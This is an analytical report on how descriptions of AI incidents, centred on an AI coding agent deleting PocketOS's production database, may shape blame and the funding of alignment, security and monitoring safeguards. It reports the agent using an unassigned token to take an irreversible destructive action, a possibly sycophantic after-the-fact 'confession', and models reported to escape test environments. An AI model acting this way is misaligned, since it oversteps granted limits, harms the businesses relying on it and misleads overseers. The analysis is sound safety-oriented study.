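# How the framing of AI incidents shapes which safeguards get funded

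## Two descriptions of the same incident

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does damage, people frame the incident by saying what the problem was, what caused it, who is responsible and what should be done. Two common descriptions are that an AI system misbehaved and that people left software with access it should not have had. The choice between them could affect funding, since the first suggests a need for research on how AI models behave and the second suggests a need for ordinary computer security. Whether it does is an empirical question. The deletion of a company's database in April 2026 is a useful example because both the company and its hosting provider published detailed accounts.

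### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions such as searching files, running commands and calling other services. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try out changes before customers see them.

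The agent encountered a credential that did not match. It then searched other files and found an API token, a string of characters that a program uses to prove it has permission to act. The token gave access to PocketOS's account at Railway, the company that hosted its data. The agent used the token to send Railway a single command to delete the storage volume that held the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be lost too.

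Jer Crane, the founder, described the incident on the social network X the next day, under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. That Saturday, rental firms had no record of who the customers at their counters were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. According to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), the post had more than 6.8 million views by the following Wednesday. Crane had announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that the work took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. The lasting harm was an outage of more than 30 hours and a lot of manual repair.

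### What a frame selects

Nobody disputes that sequence, but people disagreed about what kind of event it was. Communication researchers have standard terms for such disagreements. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text. Framing can promote a definition of the problem, an interpretation of its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended treatment, but Entman noted that a text need not include all four. For example, a news story can name a cause and a culprit without recommending a remedy.

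Two public catalogues of AI harms describe the causes of the PocketOS outage differently. The AI Incident Database has a short entry that mentions the agent, the "broadly scoped API token" and PocketOS's role as deployer, without singling out any of them as the culprit. The entry in the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". That entry's summary is software-generated, and the OECD says it is not an official view. Still, anyone who searched the monitor for the cause of the outage would have read that it was the agent's decision.

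### The agent frame

The agent frame describes an incident as misbehavior by an AI system. In this account of the PocketOS incident, the company had given its agent written safety rules. The agent met an obstacle on a minor job and, instead of asking for help, took a key that nobody had assigned to it and destroyed the company's data. When asked why, it admitted to breaking the rules. Computing's headline, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, uses this frame, as does Euronews's, *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026). The Euronews report said that the system "independently chose" to wipe the data.

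In this description, the cause is a choice the agent made, and the fault lies with the agent and the firms that built it. Reporters were confused about which firms those were. Mallett (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operated Cursor, and Leib called Cursor a Railway product. The incident would have been avoided if the agent had stopped and asked, so the remedy is alignment research, which tries to make an AI system's behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A laboratory might, for example, train a model on tasks in which a credential fails and reward it for reporting the failure, or measure how often it picks up keys it should not use.

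Much of the frame's force came from the "confession", which is its weakest evidence. When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". A language model generates such an explanation from the material in its context, which here included the rules, the deletion and an angry question. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* made this point and added that agents can be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. The rule on destructive actions that the agent quoted also concerned commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, whereas the deletion went through Railway's interface. Most people would understand that the rule's purpose covered both. But the case for misbehaviour rests on the logged command and the written instructions, and would be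 just as strong without the confession.

### The boundary frame

The boundary frame describes the same incident as a failure of permissions, isolation or configuration set by people. Its central idea is the trust boundary, the line in a computer system where data or actions pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one and must be checked. Railway's interface sat on such a line, and it checked only that the token was valid. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the request got the same response as an automated release script would have got. Users had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through Railway's website, but no way to undo one that a program requested directly.

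Least privilege is the security rule that each person or program should have only the access its task requires. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete everything the company kept at Railway. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. Staging looked like a sandbox but was not one, because an agent working there could read a live key and send commands to the live system.

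In this frame, the cause is a set of decisions that people made about access before the agent started, and the fault lies with whoever made them, chiefly Railway in Crane's version. The harm would have been avoided, on this view, if the token had lacked the power to delete or the deletion had been delayed. The remedy is conventional security controls. IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), written for security managers, gives typical advice. It recommends defining the most destructive thing each agent can do without human approval and enforcing that limit in the infrastructure, keeping backups where no production or AI credential can reach them, and requiring approval according to the possible damage rather than the type of task. American Legal Blogger's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) more generally places responsibility on the governance around such tools and describes poor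 judgement as a characteristic of the technology.

People who accept the boundary frame can still disagree about which boundary failed. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab answered that Railway offered narrower tokens, down to a single project and environment, though he conceded that the broadest kind was the easiest to create. *Empty Pockets*, an article on the software-disaster site The Daily WTF, describes creating a token and finding that even the narrowest kind could do anything inside its environment, including deletion. So a token confined to staging would have stopped the agent, but a token for managing the live service's domains, which is presumably what PocketOS needed, would not have.

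### Why both can be true

The loss happened because an agent issued a destructive command nobody had requested and a system carried it out with no delay or check. If either had been absent, the rental firms would have had their bookings on Saturday morning, so each is a cause, and a person who says "the cause" has picked one of them. Brinsa (2026), a consultant who treats the word "rogue" as an excuse in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, still granted that the agent broke its written rules. The agent also stayed within the access that the token gave.

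This leaves the funding question open. Let *p* be the chance that an agent, on a given task, attempts a destructive action no one asked for, and *q* the chance that the system around it lets such an action do serious harm. If the two are independent, the chance of serious harm per task is *p* × *q*, so halving *p* helps exactly as much as halving *q*. Where additional money should go depends on what each reduction costs, and no description of a single incident contains that information.

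The two remedies also help in different cases. A delay on deletions protects against a careless employee, a thief with a stolen token or a faulty script, as well as an AI agent. A model that reliably stops to ask would be safer on every badly configured platform, including those whose owners will never fix them, and in jobs that require dangerous permissions.

Independence can also fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argued explicitly for the boundary frame after two incidents that came to light in July 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. Anthropic's models got out through a configuration error, according to the company, whereas OpenAI's exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. The article concluded from both that what a model may reach now matters more than how intelligent it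 is. This fits the Anthropic case well but the OpenAI case less well, because a model that can break out of its enclosure raises *q* by its own behaviour, so the enclosure's strength depends partly on the model inside it.

### The third account: negligence

Many readers blamed PocketOS for being careless, rather than the agent or the platform. "It's also a PocketOS failure," The Daily WTF wrote, and listed the lapses: a powerful key left in a plain file, documentation about backups left unread, and no recent copy of the data with any other provider. The article also supposed, without any record of the company's settings, that PocketOS had switched off Cursor's approval prompts. It was sceptical of Crane's demand that Railway ask for confirmation before a deletion, since most cloud providers don't ask when a program presents valid credentials. On this view, customers are responsible for using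 dangerous tools safely.

Crane rejected the charge. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied to critics, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quoted a longer defence, in which he compared himself to a driver who crashes in a car without airbags. The first reply is poor by the standards of computer security, under which a program has access to any key it can find. The airbag comparison is better, because Railway itself admitted that its design steered customers towards the broadest token, and a small firm can reasonably expect a feature sold as a backup to survive the deletion of the original.

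The negligence account and the boundary frame both lead to spending on narrower keys, separate backups and tighter supervision, but they differ over who pays. If Railway is at fault, the platform rebuilds its interface for all its customers at once, whereas if PocketOS is at fault, every customer has to buy or build the protection separately, and many small ones won't.

### Three groups of safeguards

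To trace the money, this report sorts safeguards into three groups. Alignment research changes what an agent tries to do. Conventional security controls, such as access rights, network isolation, logging and backups, limit what any software or person can reach or do, whatever they try. Behaviour monitoring means watching a model's actions or written reasoning for signs of misconduct. At PocketOS, a monitor might have read the agent's command before it ran and held it for a human. A monitor that only raised an alarm would have been useless with only nine seconds to respond.

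Monitoring is both an alignment safeguard and a security safeguard. Alignment researchers study it because a model's reasoning can reveal its goals, and security teams buy it because they already watch networks and employees in much the same way. Funding for monitoring is therefore weak evidence that either framing influenced the decision.

Everyday vocabulary makes the sorting harder because "guardrail" can mean a sentence in a model's instructions, a filter on its commands or a switch that an administrator sets. Cursor used the word for a feature that can stop an agent's destructive commands, and Railway used it for a product that disables certain actions for ordinary members of a team. Abdelwahab also described tests of the behaviour of Railway's in-house AI assistant. Those tests are closer to alignment work, but they did not apply to a customer's agent that sent its command straight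 to the interface. The repairs Railway made within four days of the deletion were conventional controls: a 48-hour delay on deletions through the interface and a matching delay for backups.

### The chain from words to money

The claim that framing shapes funding has five steps. Someone describes an incident, and readers infer from the description who or what is to blame. That judgment inclines them toward one remedy over another. Their preference affects a budget decision in a company, laboratory, foundation or legislature, and then someone spends the money as budgeted.

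The claim that framing shapes funding fails if any step between the two fails. Readers might blame the agent and still want better access controls. A security chief might want better controls but have a budget that was fixed a year earlier. A firm might spend its "AI safety" budget on a product it would have bought anyway under another name. Effects also shrink from one step to the next, so a modest influence at each of four steps could have very little effect on spending. A match between descriptions and spending would not by itself prove that one caused the other, because a firm that sells access controls has its own reasons to describe incidents as failures of access.

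The PocketOS incident gives an early reason to doubt that what people blame determines the remedy they propose. Crane put a confessing agent in his title and wrote that it had acted "entirely on its own initiative". He then demanded confirmation for destructive operations, tokens with limited powers, backups stored elsewhere, published recovery times, and enforcement in the infrastructure instead of in a model's instructions. He did not demand a better-behaved model. Mallett called the agent "culpable" and advised businesses to invest in safeguards. In one sentence of his statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed both a "rogue customer AI" and the full permissions on its token, and his company responded by changing the delete function. All three used the language of the agent frame, but none recommended alignment research. However, Crane and Cooper build software for a living and had a broken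 system in front of them. Someone who has seen only the headline has much less to go on, and psychologists have run most of their framing experiments on readers in that position.

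## What framing experiments show about the choice of remedy

Someone who has read only a headline about a rogue AI agent may still have an opinion about what to do, and researchers can test how much of it comes from the wording. They write two versions of a text, randomly assign readers to one of them, and compare the remedies the two groups prefer. Most of these experiments are about crime, poverty or elections, so they apply to AI incidents only by analogy.

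### Equivalence and emphasis

Equivalence framing describes the same facts in opposite terms. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known example. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Most people took the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number who would die, most people took the gamble.

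Simply Psychology's *Framing Effect* describes a similar test on experimental economists who were about to attend a conference. Researchers described the difference between the early and late fees as a discount to one group and as a penalty to the other. The wording influenced the junior economists but not the senior ones, so results from the general public may not apply to experienced professionals.

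Emphasis framing stresses different causes or considerations, and the question about AI incidents concerns this kind of framing. "The agent broke its written rules" and "the token could delete everything" are separate facts about PocketOS, not rewordings of one fact. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a reader who learns about the token and then asks for narrower tokens may have learned something useful and has not been inconsistent. If researchers tell one group only about the broken rules and the other only about the token, they will measure the effects of information and wording together. To isolate the effect of wording, they need to give both groups all the facts and change only the headline or a few words.

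### Responsibility in television news

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar ran some of the earliest experiments on how news coverage affects who or what people blame for a problem and who they think should fix it. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), he distinguished episodic reports, which follow a particular case, such as one family without an income, from thematic reports, which describe the general picture, such as the trend in poverty rates. Participants watched recorded news containing one kind of report and then answered questions about responsibility. Those who saw episodic reports on poverty were more likely to hold poor people responsible, while those who saw thematic reports were more likely to name social conditions or the government. The strength of the effect varied by topic.

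Iyengar distinguished judgements of responsibility for causing a problem from judgements of responsibility for treating it. The argument about AI funding tends to merge the two, although Crane's demands after the deletion show that they can differ.

Coverage of PocketOS was largely episodic, since it followed one founder, one agent and the events of one Saturday. A thematic report would have described how many companies leave live credentials where an agent can read them. If Iyengar's result carries over, episodic coverage should lead audiences to hold whoever appears in the story responsible. That could be the agent, but it could also be Crane or Railway, so the distinction between episodic and thematic news only loosely matches the one between the agent and boundary frames.

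### Crime as a beast or a virus

In a closer parallel, *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether a metaphor for crime changes the policy people want. They first asked 28 people what to do about a literal wild beast or a literal virus in a city. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and prevent its spread.

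In one experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but both versions gave the same crime figures. When the students wrote down what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others favoured social reform, such as better schools or less poverty.

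In a second experiment, the texts differed only in whether they used the word "beast" or "virus". Among 253 people recruited online, 71% of the beast group and 54% of the virus group favoured enforcement. Many had only asked for more police, which could mean more arrests or more prevention. Sorting those answers by each person's own description of a police officer's role changed the figures to 59% and 37%. Only 7% of the participants picked out the metaphor as the most influential part of the text, while people generally cited the crime statistics.

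Another experiment resembles a funding decision, although no money was involved. Thibodeau and Boroditsky told participants that they had the resources to investigate one of four areas: education, the economy, the police or the prisons. In the analysis of 178 people, 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. When the researchers moved the metaphor from the first sentence to the last and tested new participants, the difference disappeared. They concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people understand what follows. If so, the headline of an incident report matters more than a paragraph of context at the end, but the evidence for this is a comparison of two fairly small experiments.

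The list of options may have mattered more than the metaphor. When people wrote their own proposals in the single-word experiment, 62% favoured enforcement overall, but only 30% chose an enforcement topic from the list of four. The comparison is rough because choosing what to investigate is a different task from proposing a solution. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, later found that the metaphor also affected people who picked the best solution from a list. Still, a budget is also a list of options, and a security chief whose budget form has lines for access management and logging, but none for alignment research, is unlikely to fund it, however the press described the last incident.

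### The failed replication and the reply

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) raised several objections to these experiments. The experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether "beast" had pushed people towards enforcement or "virus" had pushed them away. The rest of the text also contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which suit both metaphors and might have reinforced whichever one the reader had already read.

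Steen and colleagues therefore compared "beast", "virus" and "problem", with and without the supporting phrases. Participants ranked five policies, and each person's score was the number of enforcement policies in their top two. Three experiments, with 253 Dutch participants and then 259 and 252 Americans, found no effect of the metaphor. Each had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers ran a fourth with 1,026 people. The average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem", so the beast group was, if anything, the least in favour of enforcement.

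Reading about crime seemed to change people's preferences, whichever word the text used. In the two experiments that measured preferences both before and after reading, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Part of the rise may come from a change in the question, which was about the country's ten largest cities before the text and a single city with a crime surge after it. Still, the result suggests that news of an AI incident might increase support for forceful safeguards in general, with the choice of frame making little difference, a possibility that the debate over AI frames tends to overlook.

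The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They traced much of the disagreement to one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. In the researchers' earlier work, raters had placed this policy at 59 on a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, but new raters in 2014 placed it at 37. Steen and colleagues had followed the earlier practice of counting it as enforcement.

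Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform instead. They combined data from 350 people in the largest of the Steen experiments with data from 526 new participants, and found that 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group put an enforcement policy first. Under the old classification of the same data, the virus group appeared more favourable to enforcement.

This reanalysis weakly supports the original claim. The effect was statistically significant (p = 0.041) in a model that adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and political affiliation. But a simple test of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.16, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six if the metaphor had no effect. The model also allowed the effect to differ by sex, and its coefficients imply an effect among women and almost none among men.

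Their other new experiment is better evidence because it left out the disputed policy. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and education reform, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group (p = 0.039). This gap of 7.6 percentage points is less than half the gap among the students in 2011. In 2011 the metaphor also made more difference than whether someone was a Republican, but in the new experiment 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the metaphor's. Together, the crime experiments make it plausible that a single word has a small effect, and unlikely that it has a large one.

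In an experiment on AI safeguards, behaviour monitoring would probably be hard to classify, as neighbourhood watches were. Opinions about whether it is mainly alignment research or mainly security could change within a few years. Two researchers with the same answers from participants could reach opposite conclusions by classifying it differently. It would be sensible to have separate raters classify the safeguards first, and to report the results for monitoring separately.

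### Which remedy "rogue" suggests

Even if wording had a large effect, that would not show that the agent frame favours alignment research. Thibodeau and Boroditsky explained their results by saying that readers reasoned by analogy. Those who read that crime was a beast wanted to catch and cage it, as they would a real beast, while those who read that it was a virus wanted to find its source. A "rogue" AI agent seems more like the beast, and the closest equivalents of a cage are a sandbox, a narrower token or an off switch, which are all conventional security controls. An alignment researcher who asks why a model uses keys that nobody gave it is more like the people who wanted to find the source of the virus.

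Different words within the agent frame could also suggest different remedies. People usually dismiss a rogue employee and cancel their building pass, but teach a disobedient child to behave better. "Went rogue" might therefore increase support for access controls, while "disobeyed" might increase support for training models differently. This is speculative, but it would fit Crane's response to the deletion. Researchers could easily test it with a survey like the one about literal beasts and viruses, asking people what they would do about a rogue employee or a disobedient assistant before predicting what they would do about an AI. Experiments on AI wording more directly address the separate question of whom readers blame.

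### Opinions and actions

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. In pooled results from 91 studies of political texts, with 34,783 participants, metaphorical versions were on average more persuasive than literal ones. That average covers both metaphorical words and broader metaphorical ideas, such as treating an election as a contest of strategy. It includes the four null results from Steen and colleagues but not the original beast and virus experiments, which had no literal version for comparison.

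The average effect of framing on attitudes is likely to overstate its effect on budgets, because spending money is a behaviour, not an attitude. People can easily change an answer on a questionnaire, but a company that moves money from access controls to alignment research has to cancel a contract or turn down another team's request, and someone has to defend the decision.

The average effect of framing on behaviour may not show how framing affects budgets either. Voters and petition signers act as individuals, usually with little at stake in any single choice, while a budget passes through several people who each start with a view about what to buy. If a frame changes the opinion of the person who drafts the proposal, the others may approve it without reading the incident report. Averages across citizens provide little evidence about whether this happens, so testing it would require studies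 of security managers and grantmakers.

### Meeting both frames

In most experiments, each participant sees a single frame, but people who followed the PocketOS story often saw both, sometimes in one sentence, as in Cooper's statement to ABC News. Competing frames tend to weaken each other's effects. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in the more realistic studies where participants saw competing frames.

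The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman examined competition between frames in more detail in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They tested arguments about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally, varying which arguments people read, how strong the arguments were and how often they appeared. A frame's strength mattered more than its repetition, and competition changed the influence of framing but did not eliminate it. For AI incidents, this suggests that ten headlines about a rogue agent may not influence readers more than one clear explanation that an access token had too many permissions. It also suggests that adding a weak account that blames access boundaries to a strong one that blames the agent would not necessarily lead readers to a middle position.

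The timing of messages also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that competing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about each message as it arrived instead held on to their first opinion and gave more weight to the earlier message.

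It is unclear which pattern better describes the people who set safety budgets. If a manager skims the news in April and writes a budget in October, the effect of an April headline has probably mostly faded, and the manager may be influenced by events in September. Someone who has to write an assessment of the April incident is more likely to form a lasting judgement, and the first account they read could then influence them disproportionately. An organisation can also preserve a frame after readers have forgotten it, for example by copying the original description into a risk register or a grant application.

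### How large a direct test would have to be

Neither Iyengar nor the crime researchers studied AI incidents or asked anyone to divide money between safeguards. A direct test would be fairly simple. Participants would read about the same incident in either the agent frame or the boundary frame, with all the important facts in both versions, and then divide 100 points among alignment research, conventional security controls and behaviour monitoring. The main result would be the difference between the two groups' average points for alignment research.

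The number of participants an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect it should be able to detect. Researchers usually express effect size as *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Let σ be the standard deviation and *n* the number of people in each group. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*), which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move it. For a result to count as significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to pass that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. The true difference is *d*σ, so

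*d*σ = 2.8 × σ√(2/*n*)

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people required. The last column below converts *d* into budget points, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess that a pilot study could replace.

| Effect size (*d*) | People per group | Total for two groups | Points moved out of 100 |
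|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 98 | 196 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 3,136 | 2.5 |

The early beast and virus results would correspond to a *d* of a little under 0.4, so an experimenter who trusted them might recruit 200 people. The later choice between patrols and education corresponds to about 0.18, which requires 484 people per group. An experiment with 100 per group would detect an effect that small only about a quarter of the time, so a null result would be weak evidence against the effect. Steen and colleagues calculated that their own design needed a similar total, at least 967 participants, for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect.

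Adding two groups would make the results much more useful. One would read both frames, which is closer to what people encounter in practice. The other would read about no incident, which would show whether news of an incident changes how people divide the budget under either frame. With 484 people each, the four groups would need 1,936 participants. Asking some participants how large the total budget should be would also help, because a fixed 100 points cannot show whether an incident increases spending on everything.

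Asking people to divide the budget before they read, as well as after, would reduce the number of participants needed. If the correlation between the earlier and later answers is *r*, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.6 would cut it by 36%. But people may stick to their first answer to look consistent. Steen and colleagues dropped their own preliminary questions after two experiments because they worried that the questions were influencing the answers.

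Experimenters could bring the test closer to behaviour by having participants make a real choice, such as dividing a donation between a group that studies model behaviour and one that secures open-source software, although participants' opinions of the two groups would then affect the result. It would be harder to recruit people who control safety budgets. Researchers are unlikely to find 3,136 of them, though they can recruit thousands of members of the public online. A study of 200 budget holders could rule out a large effect of framing on their choices, but it would usually miss an effect that moved 2.5% of the money, or $25 million of every $1 billion spent.

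## Whom people blame when software is described as an agent

How an incident is described could influence spending by changing whom people blame, even if they have no opinion yet about safeguards. Psychologists have found that the description of an ordinary accident can have a fairly large effect on blame. The results for AI are less consistent, partly because people can blame the software, its developers or its users.

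### Accidents with and without an agent

A writer can usually report an accident with or without making someone the subject of the verb. *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010) compared agentive sentences such as "she toppled the candle" with non-agentive ones such as "the candle toppled". In one experiment, 236 Stanford students read about Mrs Smith, a restaurant customer whose napkin touched a candle and started a fire. Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives and reported the same damage. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers of the agentive version rated her blame at 4.83 on average, while readers of the non-agentive version rated it at 4.01. Readers of the agentive version also thought she should pay more of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, $935 compared with $689. Both differences were about half a standard deviation, larger than any in the crime-metaphor experiments.

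Wording may also affect penalties separately from blame. The researchers told another 179 students that an independent panel had already scored Mrs Smith's blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. Students made her pay more when the panel's score was higher, but the agentive version still raised the amount by an average of $153. This does not fully separate the two effects, because the researchers did not ask the students whether they agreed with the panel.

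The third experiment used an event that most participants already knew about. During the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast. The researchers gave 589 people an agentive or a non-agentive account, and about two-thirds of them also watched the video. Participants divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Those given the agentive account assigned 39% of the blame to Timberlake and 34% to chance, compared with 30% and 43% among those given the non-agentive account. The effect was similar whether or not people had seen the video.

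Subtracting the other shares leaves Jackson with about 27% of the blame in both groups, so Timberlake's extra blame came almost entirely from the share assigned to chance. If people judge AI incidents the same way, saying "the agent deleted the database" might lead those who would have blamed bad luck to blame the agent instead, without making them more lenient towards the company.

*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated both fire experiments in English with a large sample of Americans and found the same pattern. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, agentive wording had a smaller effect on blame and no detectable effect on payments.

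People's judgement of an event can also shape how they describe it. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched someone cause damage and then described what happened. Those who thought the damage was intentional were more likely to choose agentive verbs. Euronews's statement that the PocketOS agent "independently chose" to wipe the data may likewise have reflected a judgement the reporter had already made. A correlation between agentive headlines and public blame would therefore be weak evidence that the headlines caused the blame.

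### Tools, agents and the people around them

An AI system cannot pay for damage, so describing it as the agent in an incident raises the question of which people gain or lose. The most direct experiment on this question was about art. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning system, for $432,500. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected and printed the image, and none to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose published code the collective had apparently reused. Christie's told the public that an artificial intelligence had created the work.

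Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave participants a similar story in which the AI was either an artist's tool or an artist itself. Readers of the agent version held the AI more responsible. They also held the artist less responsible and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. When they divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people, they likewise assigned a smaller share to the artist and a larger share to the technologist. Readers of both versions still held the artist more accountable than any other person.

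In the PocketOS case, the artist's closest counterpart is PocketOS, which used the agent, and the technologist's is Anthropic, which built the model. On this evidence, calling the software an agent would shift blame from the customer to the laboratory. But the agent version of the story both used humanlike language and described an AI that acted more independently, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which difference had caused the shift.

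Two experiments from 2026 help separate these explanations. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system hacking into bank accounts and varied the user's part in the decision. Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated the blame of the AI and the user separately, from 0 to 100.

| What the user and the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
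|---|---:|---:|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the means, but blame did not rise further when it also chose the goal. PocketOS resembles the case where the AI chose only the means, because the company set a harmless task and the agent chose the deletion. An accurate account of the incident might lead many readers to blame the agent, even without the word "rogue".

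When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even for the same action. When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI did not fall. They also rated the developer as a major cause, despite its distance from the theft.

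In the other experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied the language of published articles about language models and recommendation systems while keeping the substance the same. They edited the articles into anthropomorphic versions, which attributed human abilities to the software, and plainer ones. For example, one version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other mentioned "the mechanisms behind them". Their main comparison included 718 Americans, who each read seven or eight pages. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms.

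Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no meaningful effect. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on the responsibility assigned to any of the three parties. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility and was inconclusive about the user's and the AI's.

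These results suggest that readers respond more to what they believe an AI did than to humanlike verbs in general. They do not rule out an effect of a headline about a particular incident. The articles in the Hou experiment explained how the technology works, and all participants then judged the same harms, described in the same words, but people who read about Mrs Smith saw the agentive verbs in the account of the accident itself.

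The term used for a system can affect what people think of it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, randomly assigned 397 people to rate one of ten terms. Participants saw "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike and less controllable than "computer program". In a second experiment, 622 people read about a manager or a system that assigned maintenance work or evaluated employees. They trusted the system more and thought its decisions fairer when the text called it an "algorithm" than when it called it "artificial intelligence".

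Langer and colleagues measured perceived control but not blame, and perceived control could affect blame in either direction. A reader who thinks nobody can fully control an AI might excuse the company that used it, or might conclude that the company was reckless to connect it to a live database.

### "Rogue" as an excuse

Critics of the agent frame argue that it protects companies. In the newsletter article *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objected to coverage of incidents in which OpenAI's agents entered outside systems, including government databases, while collecting information. He argued that "rogue" implies an agent independently decided to do something prohibited. In his view, if OpenAI had never prohibited hacking, the agents had only used the means available to them, and OpenAI was responsible for leaving those means open. He also quoted the company's statement that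 "AI agents in our research environment" had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". The agents are the subject of that sentence, and OpenAI appears only as the owner of the research environment.

Higgins's evidence that the prohibition was missing is weak. He inferred this from a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a review of the agents' internet access but did not say what restrictions had been in place. Higgins's broader claim that AI cannot take independent actions is also hard to reconcile with the PocketOS deletion, which nobody had requested.

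Brinsa made a stronger version of the argument, which applies whether or not an agent broke its rules. However independently an agent acts, people chose the model, connected it to tools, issued its credentials and decided which actions needed approval. Brinsa imagined an agent that discloses private information while handling a customer's complaint. An employee had asked only for a draft reply, but the employer had connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer had set it to send messages without confirmation. Calling that agent "rogue" would hide the employer's and developer's decisions, which are the ones somebody could change. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission has also objected to treating AI tools as independent actors.

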